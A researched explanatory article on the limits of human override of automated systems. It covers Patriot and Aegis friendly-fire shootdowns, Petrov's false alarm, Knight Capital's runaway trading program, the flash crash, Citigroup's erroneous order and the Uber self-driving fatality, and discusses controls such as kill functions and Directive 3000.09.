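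At the command centre, the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But the software was in automatic mode and a hostile track was on the screen, so returning a launcher to ready met the last condition for firing, and the first available launcher engaged. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The override failed because the software treated the change of status as permission to fire.

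According to Central Command's summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) supports Hawley's version. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown but relied on unnamed Army sources for the incident itself. They told him that the order set off an automatic launch, and that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working, so a full reconstruction may be impossible.

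The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it looked, though it made everyone more confident. Suppose each of two batteries wrongly reports a missile for one track in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same track only one time in 10,000. If a single cause can fool both, they may be wrong together almost one time in 100, and the second report adds almost no evidence. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, a cause that could affect several batteries at once.

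According to Riggs, the crew could have opened a display showing whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check it. Whether the display would have helped depends on what the radar was tracking. If it was tracking the F/A-18, as Central Command concluded, the speed would have revealed the mistake. Hawley's 2017 account holds that the radar was tracking nothing real, and that the interceptor flew to the false target's position, switched on its own seeker and found the jet. In that case, the display would have shown the false target's speed, which might have been plausible for a missile.

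The crew could still have aborted the interceptors after launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, although Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair and based on hindsight, because he doubts the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. Crew members have little reason to abort an engagement they believe is going well, and a few seconds later their screens showed the target destroyed.

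The second F/A-18 survived. Riggs's sources say that its symbol also changed to an enemy missile's, and that a battery about 160 km further back received orders to launch. That battery had more time, and its officers held fire while they examined the flight data. The account rests on anonymous sources, but it is close to a natural experiment, because a crew with the same equipment and the same kind of false classification reached the right answer when it had more time.

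### One mistaken shot in 20,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war, and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected. Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft twice, or about once for every 20,000 flights. That error rate is excellent by most standards, but 2 of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. With nine real missiles, that share would fall to 1% only if the error rate were about one in 450,000 flights.

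The problem is the same as with the rare-fault alarm that is right only 9% of the time. The Board estimated that friendly objects outnumbered enemy ones by about 4,000 to 1. It thought a heavy missile attack would require the largely automatic protocol, but judged that protocol a poor match for Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and fixing Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many earlier exercises.

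Some soldiers knew that the classifications were unreliable. Before the invasion, Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre when a missile symbol appeared and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The supposed missile was a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but the Army did not pass the warning to the units in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce false tracks for practice, just as the reactor simulator could not reproduce the conditions at Three Mile Island.

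Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that operational tests had exposed the misclassification problem years earlier, but that the results never reached operator training. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that its officers' skill at tracking other air traffic had atrophied during 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of decline in operators who only monitor. General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

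The crews' automation bias was therefore partly taught, and they could unlearn it. The day after the F/A-18 was lost, the screen at the battery near the front showed 15 incoming missiles at once while the battery's link to the command centre was down. Riggs reports that its officers had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system. His sources believe the tracks were friendly aircraft. The same distrust would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

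### USS Vincennes, 1988: a manual decision and a misread climb

The US Navy trained its crews to be more sceptical. Its Aegis system, which tracks and engages air threats from warships, has automatic modes much like Patriot's. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's trust in its system with the Navy's preference for decisions by people. But on 3 July 1988, the captain of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes personally authorised the shot that brought down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard.

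Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, and in his August 1988 report he reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the ship's recorded data.

| Time after take-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The airliner leaves Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also use, and the ship's radar picks it up |
| About 2 minutes | The ship starts to broadcast warnings |
| About 3 minutes | Crew members hear that the aircraft is an F-14 fighter |
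| About 4 minutes | Captain Will Rogers tells his superiors that he intends to fire if it comes within 20 nautical miles (37 km) |
| About 6 minutes | Operators report that it is descending towards the ship, while the recorded data show it climbing |
| About 7 minutes | The ship fires two missiles, which hit about 20 seconds later |

The F-14 report came from an IFF check aimed at the wrong place. An operator had pointed his equipment at the airport and left it there while the airliner flew on, so he probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was sending the correct civilian code throughout. The crew also treated the lack of a reply to their warnings as a sign of a threat, as the Patriot crew later did with the Tornado's silence. Most of the ship's warnings went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, and the airliner did not answer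 the few sent on the civilian distress channel.

Fogarty attributed the reported descent to stress and fixation on the task, which led operators who believed they were looking at an F-14 to unknowingly distort the data to match the attack they expected. The report called this "scenario fulfillment". The crew had reason to expect an attack, since they were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The display made the error easier because it showed altitude only as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

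Rogers had a little under four minutes between hearing that the aircraft was a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty judged that he had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. The data reached the screens and Rogers decided in time, but the override failed because his crew misreported what the screens showed. Consent mode gave no protection because he based his consent on that false report.

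The Vincennes crew misread the system's data rather than weighing it and rejecting it, although Kahn and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that distrust of a system can be as dangerous as trust. An automatic comparison of the reported and measured altitudes would have immediately shown the crew's mistake.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983: reasons and time to doubt

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of someone correctly overruling a warning system. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow when satellite warnings indicated the launch of an American nuclear missile, and then of four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

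In interviews years later, he gave several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because an attacker who fired five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The satellite system was new and he did not trust it. The staff watching the satellites' visual images could see no launch, and ground radar did not later confirm one.

Petrov's first reason, that a real attack would begin with more missiles, is stronger than it may seem. Suppose that when the siren sounded, he thought an attack and a false alarm equally likely. If one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like this one, the odds become 50 to 1 against an attack. The Patriot crews could not use this argument, because a real attack on a battery would look like a single missile heading for it.

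Petrov also had more time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to the Soviet Union, and ground radars would detect any warheads well before they landed. He had only a few minutes to make his report, but wrongly reporting a false alarm would not by itself have lost the war, because the radars and other officers could still have corrected the mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they would be dead in a minute if they wrongly held fire.

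His case is a single success, known mostly from his own account, and he admitted that he had not been sure. It does not prove that a person in the loop will prevent catastrophe, although it is sometimes cited as proof. He was also an engineer who knew his system's weaknesses well, whereas the Patriot crews had learned to trust their system.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024: five minutes to a ceasefire

Thirty-six years after the Vincennes, another American cruiser misidentified aircraft, this time American ones. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first destroyed its target just after the crew ejected, and the second narrowly missed. The Navy released its investigation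 in December 2025.

The carrier's group faced a real threat and shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to the Navy summary quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. But several sources of information were failing. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports repeated faults in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too.

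According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed and labelled the two jets "unknown". They then mistook the jets for cruise missiles. As with the Tornado, people treated missing identification as a sign of an enemy because they assumed the equipment was working.

At 11:25 p.m. GMT, a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track that the group had taken for a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The cruiser launched its two missiles about a minute apart. The battle watch captain, who should have intervened, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. By then, an order could not have prevented the second launch. To prevent it, someone would have had to understand the first mistake, reach the cruiser and be believed within about a minute. The War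 Zone also reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

Neither Marine Corps Times nor The War Zone reports any attempt to abort the second missile. The aircrew it was aimed at saw it turn towards them, lit their afterburners and prepared to eject. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

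Human override failed twice. Before the first launch, the captain had the authority to withhold fire but did not understand what he was seeing, and his team could not help him. After that launch, others understood the situation, but the order to stop came too late. The investigators called the captain's decision wrong in light of all the information available to him, a harsher verdict than Fogarty had given on Rogers. The Navy relieved the captain of command in January 2025. It also found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and has spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies.

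### Does a veto of a few seconds count as human control?

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that a few seconds to veto an engagement does not give the operator real control. In that time, they say, the operator has only the information the computer displays and cannot look for more, so the only sensible course is to agree. On this view, the operator's presence adds nothing except a person to blame. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding rules on autonomous weapons, including effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate them in time.

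Hawley provides much of the evidence for this view, although he does not oppose automated air defence. The US military had long required "positive human control" of such systems without defining the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. He thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

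Defenders of faster engagement argue that waiting can be deadly. When an Iraqi jet attacked USS Stark in 1987, the frigate's automatic close-in gun was on standby and the crew fired nothing in its defence. Two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The case for speed is stronger in large attacks because one operator may not be able to approve every engagement in time. If ten missiles have to be engaged within a minute and each approval takes nine seconds, the operator can approve only six. Hawley accepts that such attacks clearly require a high level of automation and warns that operators who distrust it can be overwhelmed.

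After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, and Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done.

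In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021), who work for a consultancy in human-machine design, propose a compromise that would require a person's consent except when the time available is close to zero. They argue that having to consent keeps operators engaged and reduces automation bias.

The shootdowns support this only in part. Captains made the decisions on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, and the crew that shot down the Tornado probably approved the shot too. The F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 is the only one in which the responsible officer, by Hawley's account, had not meant to fire. A true consent mode would have prevented that launch unless someone mistook the track for a missile and approved it. Requiring approval does not help when the people approving share the computer's false picture.

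The more promising changes take place before an engagement begins. Commanders can narrow the criteria for classifying something as a missile, give returning aircraft a protected route and test their IFF after take-off. They can also use automatic mode only against the kinds of target that leave no time for any other mode, and turn it off when friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles. These are also forms of human control, and the people making the decisions have hours instead of seconds. They would leave fewer errors for the operator to catch, but an operator would still be needed, because nobody planning the Tornado's flight could have known that its IFF would fail without a warning.

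### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each engagement. A commander can satisfy it by deciding when and where to switch on an automatic mode, and against which targets.

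The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the period, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let people intervene and end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts supervised ones that defend crewed bases and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people.

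The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear information on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A battery that could fire in response to the order "ready" would have trouble meeting this requirement. But the directive sets no minimum time for a veto. A designer could give the operator a working abort button and three seconds to use it, and only realistic trials would show whether that is enough.

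The directive does require realistic testing, which may reveal problems like those seen in Patriot's own trials. The Army changed crew training after 2003 and now teaches crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017, Hawley reported that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in trials of new Patriot software, particularly when operators faced unscripted events they had not practised.

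## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes to stop a trading program

People can fail to stop a system even when they have far more time than a Patriot crew. On 1 August 2012, a program at the American stockbroker Knight Capital began flooding the stock exchanges with unwanted orders as soon as trading opened. Senior staff noticed something odd at the opening, and disconnecting the program would have stopped the orders. They continued for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

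The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, investigated and detailed its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### One server out of eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of its orders went through a program called SMARS, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. An order to buy 10,000 shares might go out as 20 child orders of 500. Such a program has to count the shares it has bought so that it stops at 10,000.

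Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, used to do this counting. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and did not test what Power Peg would do without it. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders without end if anything started it.

Power Peg did not run for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) announced a scheme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and the programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that determines which function SMARS runs. "Yes" selected the new scheme on servers with the new code but still selected Power Peg on any server without it.

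Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When trading began at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly while the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. SMARS made about 4 million trades from 212 parent orders, covering 154 stocks and 397 million shares.

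### Ninety-seven emails

Knight could have caught the error before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., orders from some customers for early trading triggered 97 automatic emails to a group of Knight staff before 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled".

Nobody acted on the emails because Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They would not count as alarms under ISA-18.2, a standard used in control rooms, because nobody had to respond to them. A busy reader could also easily take "Power Peg disabled" as confirmation that a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier was still off. Nobody asked why a current program was generating messages about that function, even after the market opened, when the emails could have led staff to the cause.

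Senior staff noticed the trouble elsewhere, in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. A large position began to build up there at the opening. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The monitoring screen gave no alarm and did not display the limit, so viewers had to know it already. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy, and its figures were wrong that morning. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which program was responsible.

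Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. The two positions together grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit in the first second. An automatic stop at that limit might have halted legitimate business too often, but one at $100 million would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions. The same percentage loss on $100 million would have been $7 million.

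### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technicians tried to fix SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

The fault came from the one server that lacked the new code. When Knight removed that code from the other seven, they ran Power Peg too, because customers' orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes". If Knight's systems divided the orders evenly, the removal raised the share of new flagged orders that went wrong from one in eight to all of them. Undoing the latest change is still usually a sensible first step, because new faults often come from new code.

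Like the operator who cut the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island, Knight's technicians acted promptly and competently on a wrong diagnosis. They could have tested that diagnosis first. Until they removed the code, all the runaway orders came from a single server, so comparing the servers would have shown which one was at fault. Removing the code from one server and watching the result would have revealed the mistake with much less damage. But SMARS had no control that compared the orders leaving it with the orders coming in, so the technicians had no ready way to measure which server was sending the runaway orders.

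Knight lost money throughout the diagnosis because the program was still running. A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. At that rate, a five-minute discussion cost about $51 million. The failed repair presumably made the later minutes worse, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares.

### Why nobody cut the connection

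Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the exchanges without diagnosing the fault. This would have put the program in a safe state, although Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought.

The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to serious incidents and relied mainly on its technology team to find the problem. Technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system but had none, so a technician who disconnected one would have had to justify the lost business on personal judgement alone. Knight also had no automatic limit on SMARS. It knew how to build one, since one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when their results went beyond set limits.

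Disconnecting early can be the right choice even when staff aren't sure there is a fault. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a needless ten-minute disconnection would have cost Knight $5 million in lost business. Ten more minutes of a real fault cost about $100 million, so disconnecting was the better choice if the chance of a real fault was above 5%. Staff did not know the rate of loss that morning, and their monitoring screen was too far behind to show it. They could have acted quickly only on a threshold that someone had set in advance.

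Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether other systems could send erroneous orders, and the SEC criticised this response as too narrow. The SEC also concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the 2012 loss. That is probably true, but such a check only protects against installation errors, while a limit on the total position would have limited the loss whatever the cause.

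### Five seconds in May 2010

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic stop took effect before anyone knew what was causing the trouble. US share prices had already been weak that day because of the Greek debt crisis. In the afternoon, heavy selling hit the E-mini, an S&P 500 index futures contract traded on CME Group's Chicago exchange. The selling pushed the index down about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's summary of the official findings, *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's system automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to CME Group, the contract had reached its low by then and afterwards began to rise.

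The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, wrote the official report jointly. Later papers cite the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* for a chronology in which the pause was meant to stop further price declines. In slides published that May, the SEC (2010) wrote "Rebound begins with CME Stop Logic functionality", using the name of the pause mechanism. CME Group (2010) went further and credited the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally", because it let traders enter, change or cancel orders.

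The timing fits CME's claim, but one recovery after one pause is weak evidence of cause, and CME was praising its own product. *Rock around the Clock* (2014), a computer model of slow and fast traders, offers another explanation for quick recoveries. In the model, fast traders cancel their orders so often that their quotes always reflect current conditions, which helps prices recover soon after a crash. If real traders behaved the same way, the E-mini might have recovered without a pause.

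Critics have disputed the official account of the cause more than its account of the trading pause. The regulators emphasised a large automated sale of E-minis by a mutual fund. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports an objection from the data company Nanex, which found that most of the fund's sales came after the price had reached its low. The pause took effect without anyone having to identify the cause, whereas Knight's staff kept their program running while they looked for the cause of their problem.

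The pause was also too short for most people to use. Five seconds is less than the roughly six-second response time in the earlier train example, and few traders could have read the market, made a decision and placed an order in that time. Computer programs probably placed most of the new orders. A committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

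Stopping one market did not protect the others. *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020) criticises the lack of coordination, because CME paused trading and the NYSE did not. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since the NYSE had a mechanism that slowed trading in individual shares, and it took effect more often from 2 p.m., according to the SEC's slides. But other exchanges could keep trading the same shares. Some shares sold for a penny because the only remaining offers to buy were "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expected to trade. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades.

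### Citigroup, 2022: 711 warnings, 18 of them visible

Ten years after Knight's loss, a trader at Citigroup in London sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake despite several automatic limits. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a detailed timeline, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers the warnings in more detail.

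On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the order's size in a field that normally shows its value. But the price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

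A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader could dismiss the other 646 with one click and did so without reading the whole list. Reading it at one second a line would have taken about 12 minutes. A warning at the bottom should have shown the order's total value, but showed it as unavailable because market data was missing. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion for what remained of the order, and the trader clicked "OK".

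| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading program | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | $163 billion |
| Still available to sell when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

Selling began at 8:56:40, and within five minutes the main European share index outside the UK fell just over 4%. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check a junior colleague's entry, saw a large and growing position in European shares, and went back to find the error. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. Stopping the selling took nearly 14 minutes, about ten to notice the problem and three and a half to find the error and cancel the order. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million for each minute of selling.

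Automatic controls kept 94% of the order's value off the market, but without the trader's override, the software would have gone on selling the remaining $24.6 billion through the day.

Two teams should have noticed sooner. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts in six seconds and passed none of them on. While the market fell, that desk called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

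The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of an order, which Citigroup's London desk lacked, would have prevented the whole incident. The equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022. The London desk added the same limit 11 days after the mistake. Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the setting until after the incident.

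### Pre-trade limits, price bands and kill functions

The US already had a rule against failures like Knight's, the market access rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above pre-set credit or capital limits. The controls have to work before an order reaches the market, so a screen that displays positions afterwards does not satisfy the rule. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

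Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that it complied with the rule. In that review, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering how SMARS might malfunction. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, about what Knight had lost every 70 seconds, in its first case under the rule.

Exchanges also set their own trading limits. In 2010, US exchanges began a trial that halted trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. They later replaced this with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent average price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. CME now uses Velocity Logic, which interrupts trading when a price moves too far too fast (Databento, *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands*, 2025).

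Such limits protect the market better than they protect the firm making the mistake. Of the 154 stocks Knight traded by accident, the SEC identified 37 in which Knight made more than half the trades and the price moved by more than 10%. A firm can lose a lot of money in heavily traded shares without moving their prices enough to cause a halt, so it needs its own limit on what it buys and sells.

Under the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the European Union also requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which would have spared Knight's staff much of their search. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets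 Authority calls an effective kill function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough to save Knight, because its 4 million completed trades would have stood and SMARS would have replaced any cancelled orders with new ones. An effective stop also has to block new orders. The kill-function duty already applied in the UK when Citigroup's trader made the mistake in 2022, but no kill function could help in the first ten minutes, when nobody at the firm knew the orders were its own.

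Exchanges have a similar duty that does not always depend on the firm noticing the problem. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which the FCA Handbook reproduces, requires them to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because a technical problem prevents it from cancelling them itself. They must also be able to cancel orders when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, even without a request from the member.

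## The Tempe crash, 2018, and experiments on taking over from a self-driving car

The supervisor of a self-driving car has only a few seconds to step in, whereas Citigroup's trader took about ten minutes to notice a mistake and could still cancel what remained of the order. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software did not sound an alert until 0.2 seconds before.

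The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, and it had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Uber required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records and cameras. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

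### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg and predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | None yet | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, no predicted path | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | The lidar, a laser sensor, detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | |
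| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | The car leaves a bend, 74 metres from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
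| About 1 | Unchanged | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Unchanged | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Unchanged | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches off the automation |
| 0 | | Impact at 63 km/h |
| 0.7 after | | Vasquez brakes |

The software kept changing its classification of the woman walking across the road. It predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it stopped using the earlier positions whenever the class changed. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. For about four seconds, the software therefore represented her as a series of new objects that were either standing still or moving parallel to the car, even though the sensors had recorded positions that showed her crossing.

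The software also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to respond to them on a closed course with motorised dummies. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

### Why the alert came so late

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a sharper change in braking than they allowed. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber expected the operator to take over during that second, but the car gave her no signal when the delay began.

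If the hazard was still there after the second and the car could still avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it could no longer avoid one within those limits, it sounded the alert and started to slow down gently, so it braked less hard in the more dangerous situations.

The car was travelling at almost exactly 20 metres per second, the same speed as the driverless train in the earlier example, and the same formula applies. Police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. With 107 metres to go, the time available before braking had to start was 107/20 − 20/(2 × 9), or about 4.2 seconds. The software recognised the emergency 4.4 seconds after detection and alerted the operator at 5.4 seconds, which was 96% of the way from detection to impact and about a second after the last chance to stop.

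The NTSB put the limit at 3.5 seconds after detection. It seems to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at a constant speed. Neither figure leaves time to respond to the alert.

Removing the one-second suppression, which drew much of the attention after the crash, would have achieved little by itself, because Uber's rules would still have prevented hard braking once a collision was unavoidable. Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h. Uber later quadrupled the limit, and braking from the same moment under the new limit would have reduced the speed to about 38 km/h. The software lost far more time in the 4.4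 seconds before it recognised the danger.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, which were shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation probably overstates somewhat how well the system would have performed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a real car and a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed down significantly.

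Uber disabled the Volvo system for technical reasons. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber had fixed both problems by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash, so it could probably have fixed them before the crash.

### A distracted operator and a company that relied on her attention

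Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash. Records from a video service show her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

Accounts differ on what she was looking at, but in each of them she was not watching the road. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded her personal phone had distracted her.

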